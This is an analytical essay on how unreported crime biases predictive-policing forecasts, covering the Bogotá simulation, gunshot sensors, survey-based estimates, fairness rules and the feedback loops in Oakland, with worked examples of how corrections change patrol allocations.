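The Hawkes process predicted hotspots well when it was trained on all the crimes. When it was trained only on reported crimes, its predicted hotspots shifted from districts that reported little, such as Usaquén, to districts that reported more, such as Kennedy, which got an average of 3.3 too many hotspots a day. The moving average produced similar errors, so a better forecasting formula is unlikely to fix them.

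The clearest measure is how much true crime a square needed before the model marked it as a hotspot. With complete data, this threshold was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in every district that regularly had hotspots. With only reported crimes, it varied widely between districts. The figures are low because the simulation scaled down the city's population.

| District | Reporting rate | True crimes a day needed for a hotspot |
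|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Average of districts | 23% | 0.45 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to get the same attention. The test was close to a best case for the forecaster, because Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same kind of model they used to predict them.

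Akpinar and colleagues find that district reporting rates can't correct individual squares, and they have other doubts about using survey rates. Surveys usually sort victims by where they live, so if someone from Suba is robbed in the city centre, the answer counts towards Suba's rate. Reporting rates may also change once patrols arrive. They conclude that it is unclear whether correcting victims' reports is any easier than correcting arrest data, where earlier efforts failed.

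Sample size is a further problem. If the survey spread its interviews evenly, each district had about 526. In Suba, that would mean about 26 victims, five of whom had reported the crime. Three more reports would have raised the reporting rate from 19% to 31%. Even if every district had the same true rate, chance alone would typically put a district's figure about five percentage points from the average, and the published figures are typically about six points from it. Much of the difference between Bogotá's districts could therefore be noise. This doesn't weaken the simulation, where the rates were true by construction, but a city that took its weights from such a survey might mostly be correcting for chance variation.

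### What the microphones heard

Gunshot sensors come closer to an independent count. Carr and Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, compared ShotSpotter sensor alerts with 911 calls in four Washington, D.C., police districts from January 2011 to June 2013. The sensors detected gunfire in 4,483 district-hours (one hour in one district), and someone called 911 to report shots in only 982 of them.

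Some of those calls would have come anyway, because gunfire and calls about other shootings both peak at night. Carr and Doleac therefore estimated how many extra calls followed each alert, allowing for the district, the time of day, the month, the year and the number of calls at the same hour the day before. They found 12.4 extra calls reporting shots for every 100 alerts, and interpreted this as 12.4% of gunfire leading to a call. The true share would be lower if one shooting often prompted several calls.

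The reporting rate for gunfire was 9.3% in the Third District and 18.0% in the Fifth. Based on those rates, a planner using calls to map gunfire should give each call from the Third District almost twice the weight of a call from the Fifth.

But the sensors also make errors, which could account for much of the gap. Fireworks set them off, so Carr and Doleac left out New Year and the week of 4 July. Staff at seven police departments guessed that 50% to 97% of alerts were real gunfire, with an average of 67%. If false alarms prompt no calls and a third of Washington's alerts were false, residents reported about 18.5% of real gunfire rather than 12.4%. If half the alerts were false in the Third District and only 3% in the Fifth, the reporting rate would be about 18.6% in both. False-alarm rates seem unlikely to differ that much within one city, but nobody has measured the difference.

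Sensors also miss shots. In a trial in Redwood City, California, in 1997, they detected nearly 80% of test shots, and in a 2006 study they detected 99.6%. Results on real streets can be much worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) covers a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, where police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the target area:

| How police learned of the gunfire | Share |
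|---|---|
| Sensor only | 57% |
| 911 call only | 28% |
| Both | 15% |

Calls covered 43% of the total, and the sensors also detected 15 of those 43 percentage points. The sensors therefore missed about two-thirds of the gunfire that residents reported, unless many of those calls were about something other than gunfire.

With two overlapping lists of incidents, researchers can estimate how many are missing from both, which they can't do with a single list, because the overlap shows how complete each one is. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. If the acoustic sensors detect 35% of the shootings that residents report, and the same share of those that residents don't report, then their roughly 1,042 alerts imply about 3,000 shootings. Roughly half would have been neither detected nor reported.

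That estimate could be too low or too high. A loud burst in an open street is more likely than a single muffled shot to reach both microphones and neighbours, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. False alarms make the estimate too high. If a third of the sensor-only alerts were false, the estimate would fall to about 2,200.

According to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, gunshot sensor alerts in Kansas City were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classified as unfounded. Some of those alerts may still have been real shots, since officers don't always find evidence of one. Piza (2023) notes that most studies have judged the sensors accurate relative to calls for service, but this comparison is a weak test if a city doubts its call data.

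Where the sensors are placed limits their usefulness more than their accuracy does. Cities put them in their most violent neighbourhoods, so the data can't show how readily people report gunfire elsewhere. A planner needs reporting rates for both kinds of neighbourhood to divide patrols between them. Reporting rates for gunfire also may not apply to burglary or domestic violence.

Sensors are most useful for checking whether a change in the records reflects a change in crime. Carr and Doleac describe their earlier study of curfews for teenagers. The sensors picked up more gunfire while the curfews were in force, but 911 calls and crime reports fell, so a city relying on calls would have concluded that the curfews worked. Calls and reports may have fallen because fewer witnesses were on the streets.

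### Borrowing from similar neighbourhoods

Crime surveys cover more offences than microphones do, but they include too few people in any one place. Buil Gil tried to estimate the share of crimes unknown to police in 7,201 neighbourhoods of England and Wales, with about 7,200 residents each. Six years of survey interviews yielded an average of only eight crimes per neighbourhood, and 544 neighbourhoods had none.

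The standard remedy is to mix each neighbourhood's own figure with a prediction based on similar places:

estimate = w × survey figure + (1 − w) × predicted figure

w = V ÷ (V + S)

S is the variance from the small sample, and V is the variance of the real differences that the prediction misses. Suppose victims in a neighbourhood described eight crimes, five of them unknown to police, so the survey figure is 62.5%. The typical sampling error is about 17 points, so S is about 293. If similar neighbourhoods typically differ from their predictions by eight points, V is 64 and w is 0.18. If the prediction is 55%, the estimate is about 56%. The prediction gets more than four-fifths of the weight, and it uses features such as house prices, qualifications and recorded crime.

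Buil Gil also used information from adjacent neighbourhoods in each estimate. Together these steps cut the average error from 58% of the estimate to 36%. About 60% of crimes were unknown to police, so an error of 36% still amounts to about 22 percentage points. A neighbourhood with an estimated reporting rate of 40% could easily have a true rate of 18% or 62%. Buil Gil advises caution with the neighbourhood figures.

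The estimates for 348 local authorities were more accurate, with average errors of 21 to 26%. But local authorities have about 168,000 people on average, and Bristol and Manchester each have only one, so neither city can use these estimates to divide patrols between its own districts. The records are also least reliable for small areas. In a simulation of Manchester, Buil-Gil (2021) found that the share of crime unknown to police varied more between small areas than between large ones.

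Another approach is to predict crime itself. In *Where should police forces target their residential burglary reduction efforts*, Hunter, Ward and colleagues used the crime survey to calculate how many burglaries each neighbourhood should expect, given its households and surroundings. Police can compare that number with their records and investigate where the records fall short. This is a good way to choose where to look, but a shortfall does not show whether victims did not report burglaries or the neighbourhood had fewer burglaries than others like it.

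Few police analysts could do this work quickly. Buil-Gil's slides show that access to the survey's neighbourhood data took Buil-Gil 443 days.

### What the graph method has to assume

Jiang and Xie try to separate crime from reporting without a survey or a sensor. They treat a city's beats as a network in which adjacent beats are linked. For each beat, let y be the recorded count, u the logarithm of the true count and v the logarithm of the reporting rate. Their algorithm looks for the values of u and v that make this total as small as possible:

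sum of (log y − u − v)² + λ1 × sum of (difference in v between neighbours)² + λ2 × sum of (u − predicted u)²

The first term makes the estimates fit the records. The λ1 term keeps reporting rates similar in adjacent beats, and the λ2 term keeps true counts close to a prediction from population, income and education. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how strictly to enforce each assumption. The algorithm also requires the true count in every beat to be at least as high as the recorded one, so it assumes that duplicates and false alarms never outnumber missing calls.

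Even those assumptions don't determine the level of reporting. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (Wu, Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the prediction must also not include a constant term, the fixed amount that most regressions add for every place. With a constant, an analyst could double every true count and halve every reporting rate without changing the reported counts, so infinitely many answers would fit the data equally well. Leaving it out means that the model predicts exactly one incident for a beat that scores zero on population, income and education, because the logarithm of one is zero.

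Nothing about crime supports that figure, and leaving out the constant makes the estimated reporting rates depend on trivial choices. For example, an analyst could enter education as the share of residents with a high school diploma or as the share without one. Both contain the same information, but they could produce different estimates.

The method worked well in simulations that met its assumptions. In Jiang and Xie's two examples with ten areas, its estimates of the true counts were off by 3% and 13%. They also applied it to about 580,000 emergency calls made in 2019 in Atlanta's 78 police beats, where nobody knows the true counts. The estimated reporting rates were highest downtown, in midtown and in other prosperous areas, which they consider plausible because such areas have better public security.

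Another explanation is that downtown and midtown fill with workers and visitors whom the census counts elsewhere. Their real emergencies lead to more 911 calls than the resident population of these beats predicts. The method can attribute the extra calls to a high reporting rate, and a city that followed it would then send fewer units than those beats need.

Buil Gil's results also cast some doubt on the assumption that adjacent neighbourhoods report at similar rates, on which the whole method depends. After allowing for the features of each area, the similarity between adjacent neighbourhoods in England and Wales was only 0.13, where zero means none and one is the maximum. The small samples may hide a stronger pattern.

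### How much a wrong rate costs

Whether these errors matter depends on how many units they would move. The two districts from the start share ten units. District A has 500 actual incidents. District B has 200 records and a true reporting rate of 40%, so it also has 500 incidents, and each district should get five units. Without correction, B gets 4.0.

| Reporting rate assumed for B | Estimated incidents in B | Units for B |
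|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,111 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 667 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 500 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 400 | 4.4 |
| 62% | 323 | 3.9 |

An error of ten percentage points in the assumed reporting rate, in either direction, moves less than one unit, and the result is still closer to five than the uncorrected split. The correction improves the split for any assumed rate between about 27% and 60%. Outside that range it makes the split worse, and the typical error in the English neighbourhood estimates is large enough to put a planner's assumed rate outside it.

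If B's residents report as readily as A's, the uncorrected split is right, and assuming a 40% reporting rate for B would take a unit from A for no reason.

A modest survey could usually keep the estimated rate within the useful range. If B's true rate is 40%, surveying about 50 victims in B would give an estimate between 27% and 60% about 97% of the time. In a typical Bogotá district, where about 13% of people had been victims within six months, finding 50 victims would take about 400 interviews. A city could afford that for a handful of districts. Covering Atlanta's 78 beats would take about 31,000 interviews, three times as many as in Bogotá's whole survey.

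## Does a fairer forecast have to be a less accurate one?

A city that can't afford to survey every beat can still require its forecast to treat neighbourhoods fairly. Researchers often warn that this makes the forecast less accurate, nearly always measuring accuracy against recorded incidents. Residents have more reason to care about accuracy against all the incidents that actually happen, recorded or not, and a change that lowers accuracy on one measure can raise it on the other.

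Suppose one tract has more crime than another but reports less of it:

| | True incidents | Reporting rate | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tract 1 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Tract 2 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 on average |

A forecast that ranks tract 1 above tract 2 is right, but an analyst who checks it against the records will score it as wrong. If the city sends its only patrol to tract 1, the patrol covers 3 recorded incidents instead of 4.8, an apparent loss of 38%, but 10 true incidents instead of 6, a gain of 67%.

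The same arithmetic applies to whole maps. Suppose the hotspots in a fairer forecast hold 70% as many recorded incidents as those in the old forecast. If the reporting rate in the new hotspots is 70% of the rate in the old ones, both sets hold the same number of true incidents. If it is less than 70%, the new hotspots hold more true incidents, and the fairer forecast is also more accurate.

The true loss of accuracy can also be larger than the recorded loss. The fairness penalty tested in Indianapolis moved patrols away from Black and Hispanic residents, and the hotspots then contained fewer of the recorded crimes. If those residents report crimes less often than others do, the hotspots' share of true crimes fell even more than their share of recorded crimes.

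### A test in four US cities

Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) report the main test on crime data in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*. They forecast property and violent crime in four US cities, including Austin, Chicago and Minneapolis, using a neural network with two branches. One branch estimates incidents and the other estimates the reporting rate, so the network can attribute a low count to either few incidents or low reporting.

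They compared this network with another approach, which leaves the counts unchanged and adds a fairness penalty during training, as Mohler and colleagues did in Indianapolis.

Wu and Frias-Martinez measured accuracy with the F1 score, which suits forecasts that either flag a place or don't. It combines precision, the share of flagged places that had a crime, with recall, the share of places with a crime that the forecast flagged:

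F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect forecast scores 1. One with precision and recall of 20% scores 0.2.

The two-branch network improved fairness in 69% of the settings tested for property crime and 85% of those for violent crime. The loss of accuracy varied by city. For property crime, F1 fell from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis but did not change in Chicago. The fairness penalty could reduce accuracy much more. In Austin, it cut F1 for violent crime from 0.201, which was already low, to 0.090.

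All these scores compare forecasts with recorded crime because, as Wu and Frias-Martinez acknowledge, no ground truth exists for the crimes that actually happened. This can greatly distort F1. Suppose one crime happens in each of ten places and residents report three of them. A perfect forecast flags all ten places, but its precision against the records is 30%, so its F1 is 0.46. A forecast that flags only the three places with a report has an F1 of 1, although it misses seven of the ten crimes.

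Police learned of about 31% of US property crimes in 2024. If that rate applied everywhere, and no place had more than one crime in a forecast period, a perfect forecast of true property crime would score only about 0.47 against police records. The lower score in Minneapolis could reflect a real loss of accuracy, or the network's forecasts could have moved closer to true crime and further from the records. Similarly, Chicago's unchanged score doesn't show that making the forecast fairer left its accuracy unchanged.

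### An earlier success and some newer tests

An earlier model seemed to avoid the trade-off. Wu, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez (2020), in *Addressing Under-Reporting to Enhance Fairness and Accuracy in Mobility-based Crime Prediction*, report that it improved fairness and accuracy together. It treats a city's recorded crimes as a random count with an average of π × λ, where λ is the average number of true crimes and π is the reporting rate. Two formulas supply these values:

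log λ = a constant + effects of where people gather

log (π ÷ (1 − π)) = a constant + effects of conditions such as poverty and unemployment

The researchers used mobile-phone records to find each city's busiest places and measure how spread out those places were. The second formula keeps the reporting rate between 0 and 100%.

This is encouraging, but the model predicts recorded crime, so its accuracy shows only how well it matches the records. Adding poverty and unemployment can improve that match whether they affect the amount of crime or the share reported, since the counts depend on the product of the two. The model also predicts totals for whole cities, so it doesn't help a planner divide patrols within a city.

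Newer tests have the same limitation. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, some scenarios were both fairer and more accurate than others, but the simulation used recorded crimes to represent all crimes. In Bristol, one of the models Bo and colleagues tested explained 94% of the variation in recorded crime rates for 2022, but a model could reach that score by predicting very well which residents report crime.

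Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, argue, by contrast, that the trade-off is inherent. They derive a formula for the lowest error rate that any yes-or-no classifier can reach under a given fairness limit. Estimating it requires only each case's group and probability of a positive outcome. A city could use the result to check whether its forecast gives up more accuracy than it has to. But if the probabilities come from police records, the result gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy measured against those records, which may be far from the true loss.

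The Bogotá simulation is an exception, because Akpinar and colleagues generated the true crimes themselves. When they corrected the forecasts with district reporting rates, fairness and true accuracy between districts generally improved together, but the choice of individual squares didn't always improve. In the Engativá district, the correction seems to have moved the crime threshold for hotspots further from the correct level.

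Outside policing, a few data sets contain both a biased and a less biased version of the same outcome. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one with 856 school records, which included people's guesses of how each pupil would do and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the guesses, applied ten fairness methods, and scored the predictions against both versions. They found the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when scoring against the guesses, but the two could rise together when scoring against the actual results.

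This is good evidence that biased outcomes can create an apparent trade-off. But Defrance and colleagues point out that such data sets are rare and often small, and the actual results may contain some bias too. School results also differ from crime because the school eventually records a result for every pupil.

### How a fairness rule can correct the records

In theory, a fairness rule can make up for under-reporting without any estimate of the reporting rate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for a rule called Equal Opportunity, which requires a model to catch the same share of positive cases in each group. A crime forecast following this rule would flag the same share of the squares with a recorded crime in each part of the city.

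Suppose the most accurate possible forecast would flag 1,000 map squares tonight, and 80% of them will have one crime each. Residents of the north report every crime, but residents of the south report only 40%.

| Area | Flagged squares | With a crime | With a recorded crime | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | 560 | 560 | 140 |
| South | 300 | 240 | 96 | 204 |

A model trained to match the records would stop flagging the southern squares, because flagging them produces 204 apparent errors and leaving them unflagged produces 96.

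Equal Opportunity prevents the model from dropping only the southern squares, because it would then catch a smaller share of recorded crimes in the south than in the north. It would have to drop the northern squares too, which would produce 560 + 96 = 656 apparent errors, compared with 140 + 204 = 344 for flagging both sets. The model therefore flags both, which is the most accurate forecast of true crime.

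The reliable records from the north keep the forecast for the south from collapsing. This only works if the north is large enough and the forecast good enough. When the only problem is unreported crimes, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

Here η (eta) is the share of squares where even the best forecast is wrong, r is the share of squares in the under-reporting area, and ν (nu) is the share of crimes there that go unreported. In the example, η is 0.2, r is 0.3 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.29. If the under-reporting area instead had 60% of the squares, the condition would hold only if its residents reported more than about 38% of crimes.

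Other fairness rules can fail on the same data. Equalized Odds also requires equal rates of false alarms. When the forecast correctly flags a southern square and nobody reports the crime, the records count the flag as a false alarm. The best forecast then appears to treat the south unfairly, so the rule forbids it.

Demographic Parity requires the model to flag the same share of squares in each area, much as patrol parity requires equal average patrol. Blum and Stangl judge it inadequate, mainly because it fails when positive cases are missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later worked out exactly when it succeeds. Demographic Parity would work in the example above, because a square with an unreported crime stays in the data and is only recorded as quiet.

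Researchers disagree about how well reweighting works. Blum and Stangl proved that giving extra weight to recorded positives in the disadvantaged group can correct for either mislabelled or missing cases, but not always for both at once. In the experiments in *How to be fair?* (2024), reweighting corrected for missing cases but not for mislabelled ones. That failure is worrying for police data, because an unreported crime can leave a square mislabelled as quiet.

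Mislabelling cases also seems to do more damage than leaving people out of the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested both on a disadvantaged group, relabelling from none to all of its positive cases as negative. The models then caught fewer of the group's positives relative to other people's, and this gap widened much more than when members of the group were removed from the data. Even relabelling a fifth of the positives could have a sizeable effect. For comparison, more than half of US burglaries go unreported to police.

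### Whether crime records meet the conditions

Blum and Stangl assume that positive cases are equally common in both groups. For crime, this means that the north and the south have the same true rate, but whether they do is usually what the city is trying to find out. Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption may be unrealistic, but cite evidence that some alleged crimes occur at similar rates across groups with very different arrest rates. Drug offences may be a good example, but PredPol says it leaves them out of its forecasts.

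The proof also works only if one group has accurate records, and few cities have such a neighbourhood. In the example, if residents of the north reported 41% of crimes, the national rate for burglary, the north would have only 230 recorded crimes in its 700 flagged squares. Flagging both areas would then produce 674 apparent errors and flagging neither would produce 326, so the fairness rule would lead the model to forecast no crime in any of the 1,000 squares.

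Reporting rates must also differ only between the groups, so that every crime in the south is equally likely to go unreported. In New York, reporting speeds varied widely between census tracts, and race or income explained little of this. Enforcing Equal Opportunity between two large groups would leave most of those local differences uncorrected.

The proof is also hard to apply in practice. It concerns yes-or-no forecasts, and its model gives each square either a high or a low chance of a crime. In real cities, the chance varies continuously from square to square, and few squares have a chance above 50% during a single shift. If none do, the forecast with the fewest errors is "no crime" everywhere, with or without a fairness rule. Police avoid this by ranking squares and patrolling, for example, the top 50, but the proof doesn't cover rankings.

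Sharma and Deshpande relax some of these assumptions. They show that the result still holds when the best forecast is wrong more often in some squares than in others, as long as its error rate stays below a limit under 50%. They also extend the result to any data where the most accurate rule is already fair and, in a technical sense, robust. A fairness rule can recover the best forecast only if that forecast satisfies the rule.

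### When one area really needs more

The case for a real trade-off starts from the fact that areas often differ in need. Suppose the north and south have the same records as before, but residents of both areas report every crime. The 96 recorded crimes in the south are then the true total. The table counts errors in the 1,000 squares.

| | Errors against the records | True errors if the south reports 40% | True errors if the south reports everything |
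|---|---|---|---|
| Without Equal Opportunity | 236 | 380 | 236 |
| With Equal Opportunity | 344 | 200 | 344 |

The fairness rule nearly halves the true errors in one case and adds 108 in the other. The records are identical in both cases, so analyzing them alone can't show which case applies. *How to be fair?* re-examines an experiment by Wick and colleagues, who call the trade-off between accuracy and fairness a false notion. They are right about data in which bias created the difference between groups, but a city can't assume that bias created the difference in its own data.

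Errors on a map matter because they send patrols away from places where they could have prevented crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment with hotspot patrols in Pittsburgh. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and by 24% in chronic ones, with no sign that it moved nearby. Officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, so other cities might not get the same results as Pittsburgh.

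Suppose two chronic hotspots have 100 and 40 serious violent crimes a year, and a full-time patrol cuts crime by 24%. Sending the only patrol to the hotspot with more crime prevents 24 crimes a year. If the effect is proportional to patrol time, splitting the patrol equally prevents about 17. Equal treatment results in about seven more violent crimes a year, and better data wouldn't remove that difference.

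But the effect of a patrol may not be proportional to its time. If half the patrol time cuts crime in a place by 16%, an equal division prevents about 22 crimes. If it cuts crime by 18%, an equal division prevents about 25, more than sending the whole patrol to the busier place. The best division would normally still give the busier place more time, so an equal division would prevent fewer crimes than the best one, but the difference could be small.

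Ambulance services face the same choice, though there is much less dispute over whether their records are biased. For them, exact equality can also require a much larger sacrifice than a compromise, as in the plans for Antofagasta.

### Measuring the real trade-off

To compare the true accuracy of the ordinary and the fairer forecast, a city needs to score both against a count of incidents that doesn't depend on who calls the police. The count must also come from places that neither forecast helped to choose. For most crimes against people and households, the obvious source is a victim survey that asks where each crime happened as well as where the victim lives.

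The city would need to survey reporting rates only in the squares selected under one forecast but not the other. Squares selected under both forecasts, or under neither, can't affect the comparison.

Suppose the dropped squares have 100 recorded incidents and the added ones have 70. If residents report 50% of incidents in the dropped squares and 35% in the added ones, each set has 200 true incidents, and the fairer forecast loses no accuracy. Asking 200 victims in each set whether they reported the crime would usually estimate each reporting rate to within about seven percentage points. If 13% of people had been victims in the past six months, as in a typical Bogotá district, this would take about 3,100 interviews in total, roughly a tenth of the number needed to cover all of Atlanta's beats. The estimates would apply to each set as a whole and couldn't be used to rank the squares within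 it.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a cheaper check that can help choose where to survey. The method groups areas with similar crime records and identifies those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. The paper warns that these differences are not estimates of missing crime, so the method can't replace the interviews.

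Even a perfect measure of accuracy wouldn't show how many crimes patrols prevent. To find that out, a city would need to assign patrols at random, as in a medical trial, and vary how long they spend in each place. It would also need separate results for each group of neighbourhoods, since a patrol may prevent more crime where residents trust the police.

The trial would need survey data as well as police records, because patrols might change the share of crimes that residents report. If a patrol cuts 100 crimes to 76 but raises the reporting rate from 40% to 50%, recorded crime falls only from 40 to 38, a 5% reduction instead of the true 24%. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reduced this risk by studying serious offences, whose reporting is less likely to depend on whether police are nearby.

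To compare response times, the city needs to know when each call came in and when the first unit arrived. It could then calculate how many minutes a fairer plan adds for some callers and saves for others. Chicago couldn't do this reliably now because so many of its 911 calls have no recorded arrival time.

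## Do corrections last once patrols generate new records?

A forecast that is fair and accurate when a city adopts it can later get worse because new records enter its training data. How much worse it gets depends mainly on whether residents or police create those records.

Residents' reports can undo a correction even if patrols don't affect reporting. Take the two districts from the earlier example, A and B, with reporting rates of 60% and 40%. An analyst corrects the past year's counts to 500 a month in each district, so the department divides its ten patrol units equally. The software then retrains every month on the latest 12 months of data, but nobody corrects the new counts. After six months, the data contain 4,800 incidents for A and 4,200 for B. After a year, they contain 3,600 and 2,400, and the department again assigns six units to A and four to B.

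The original skew returns in that example, but it doesn't grow. A skew can grow when police create the records themselves, because the number of records then depends on where officers go.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a simulated population matching the city's residents and applied drug-use rates from a 2011 national health survey.

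In the police records, drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Drug use estimated from the survey was much more even and mostly followed population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It is a Hawkes process, like the model tested in Indianapolis, with this formula:

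forecast rate = background rate + the sum over past crimes of θω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here θ (theta) is the number of further crimes that one crime is expected to trigger, and ω (omega) sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.6 and ω is 5, a new record immediately raises the forecast by three crimes per day, but after one day the increase is only 0.02 crimes per day. Repeated records also raise the estimated background rate, which doesn't fade in this way. The formula treats a crime that an officer found on patrol the same as one that a resident reported.

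The algorithm would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The algorithm was only reproducing the pattern already in the records, so this result involved no feedback.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then widened over the year.

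The first result is stronger than the second. National survey rates may not fit Oakland exactly, and arrests cover dealing as well as use, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap. But the 20% increase was an assumption, and the simulation left out any crime that patrols might have prevented.

### The vendors' reply

PredPol left out arrests to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2021) gives a similar reason for avoiding drug, prostitution and nuisance offences, which are more prone to enforcement bias than homicide, robbery, assault or burglary.

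Lum and Isaac answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, that their point applied to any reasonable model trained on uncorrected crime records and wasn't a criticism of PredPol in particular. They also noted that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, had held a forecasting contest that required entrants to predict drug crime.

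A vendor can't guarantee that its customers will leave out drug offences. The Markup found that between 2018 and 2021, four agencies had used PredPol to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that agencies made their own decisions about adding offences. The police chief of one of the four, Piscataway in New Jersey, didn't recall any instructions about which offences to avoid.

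Vendors also choose data by type of offence, but feedback depends on how police learned of each incident, and officers can come across a burglary or an assault on patrol. MacDonald said that PredPol used crimes reported by victims, but experts and police told The Markup that departments' data feeds also included incidents reported by officers. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said that incidents that led to arrests at a housing complex had entered the system along with 911 calls. The software then made 2,900 predictions for the complex in 29 months.

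Developers also cite deterrence. As Akpinar and colleagues explain, supporters of hotspot patrols expect them to prevent crime, which would reduce the number of new records. Suppose an area has 100 crimes and residents report 40. If patrols prevent 7% of the crimes, residents report about 37, and officers would cancel out the drop by recording just three more crimes themselves. Whether records rise or fall therefore depends on the offence, since officers can find many drug offences by searching people but rarely catch a burglar in the act.

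### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* explains the mathematics with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, and each recorded crime is represented by a ball in an urn, with a different colour for each area. Every day, someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

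If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer should eventually spend half the time in each. But the urn doesn't tend to return to an equal split, because an area with 60% of the visits also produces about 60% of the new records. If the urn starts with six balls for one area and four for the other, the first area's long-run share of visits averages 60%, though individual runs typically end about 15 percentage points above or below that.

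If crime rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits. In Ensign and colleagues' example, an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give B 52% of them, but the urn model eventually gives it 100%.

Suppose a department makes 1,000 visits a month and has just corrected its old records, so it starts by splitting the visits equally. Each month after that, it divides the visits in proportion to the crimes officers found the month before. The table shows the average results.

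| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |

B's small lead grows because the department counts it twice. Patrols find more crime per visit in B, and the department also sends more patrols there because of the crime they found earlier.

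How quickly this happens depends on how long the department keeps old records. In the basic urn model, balls are never removed. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour and the officer made one visit a day, B's share would average only about 54% after ten years. Using only recent data, as PredPol does, helps a forecast respond to changes in crime, but it can also speed up the feedback loop.

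### Discarding some of what officers find

When officers find a crime, Ensign and colleagues' correction discards the record with a probability equal to that area's share of visits. In month 24, the department would discard 90% of the 99 crimes from B, leaving about 9.9, and 10% of the ten crimes from A, leaving nine. The remaining records are in the correct ratio of 1.1 to 1, so B's share of visits would fall back to 52% the next month.

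The department has to repeat this correction each time it retrains the forecast, using the latest division of visits. If it stopped, B's share would start to grow again.

The filter discards about 90 of the month's 109 records. The department could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of visits, as a survey analyst would. That gives 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for A and 99 ÷ 0.9 = 110 for B, the same ratio as the filter gives.

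Dividing each area's records by its share of visits also works better than the filter when there are many areas. Suppose a city has 50 areas with equal crime, and one gets 4% of the visits while another gets 1%. The filter would keep 96% of the crimes found in the more visited area and 99% in the less visited one, so the first would still have almost four times as many records. Ensign and colleagues expect their solution to extend beyond two areas, but warn that small probabilities could cause technical difficulties. Division removes the fourfold gap on average, although each record from a rarely visited area then has a large effect on that area's total.

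Neither method works for an area that officers never visit, because the area produces no officer-initiated records to weight. This is a problem for departments that send patrols only to the top-ranked hotspots.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on the Oakland drug data, using the area with the most police records, 609, and a randomly chosen area with seven. Estimated drug use in the second area was 64% of that in the first, so a correct division between the two would have given the first area 61% of the patrols. In 1,000-day simulations, the first area's share approached 100% without the filter but settled around the correct level with it.

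They also ran PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times. Without the filter, the division of patrols varied widely from run to run. The filter kept the results centred on the correct division, but they still varied, so a city using it could still divide its patrols badly in any one year.

### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer goes, so the less visited area stays in the data. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the two Oakland areas with the most police records, assuming that residents of both are equally likely to report a crime.

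| Weight given to residents' reports | Busiest area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% |

The correct share is 57%. Giving residents' reports half the weight removes most of the error, so this kind of feedback is a much smaller problem for a department that relies mainly on calls than for one that relies on arrests. But some error remains unless the department gives officers' discoveries no weight or corrects them.

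The department should filter only the crimes that officers found, because residents' reports don't depend on patrols in this model. Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit. That area has no officer-initiated records for the day, so it would otherwise count for too little.

None of this corrects for unequal reporting. If residents of the busier area reported crimes half as readily as those in the other, a department relying on reports alone would send the busier area 40% of its patrols instead of 57%. It would avoid the feedback loop but still send too few officers there.

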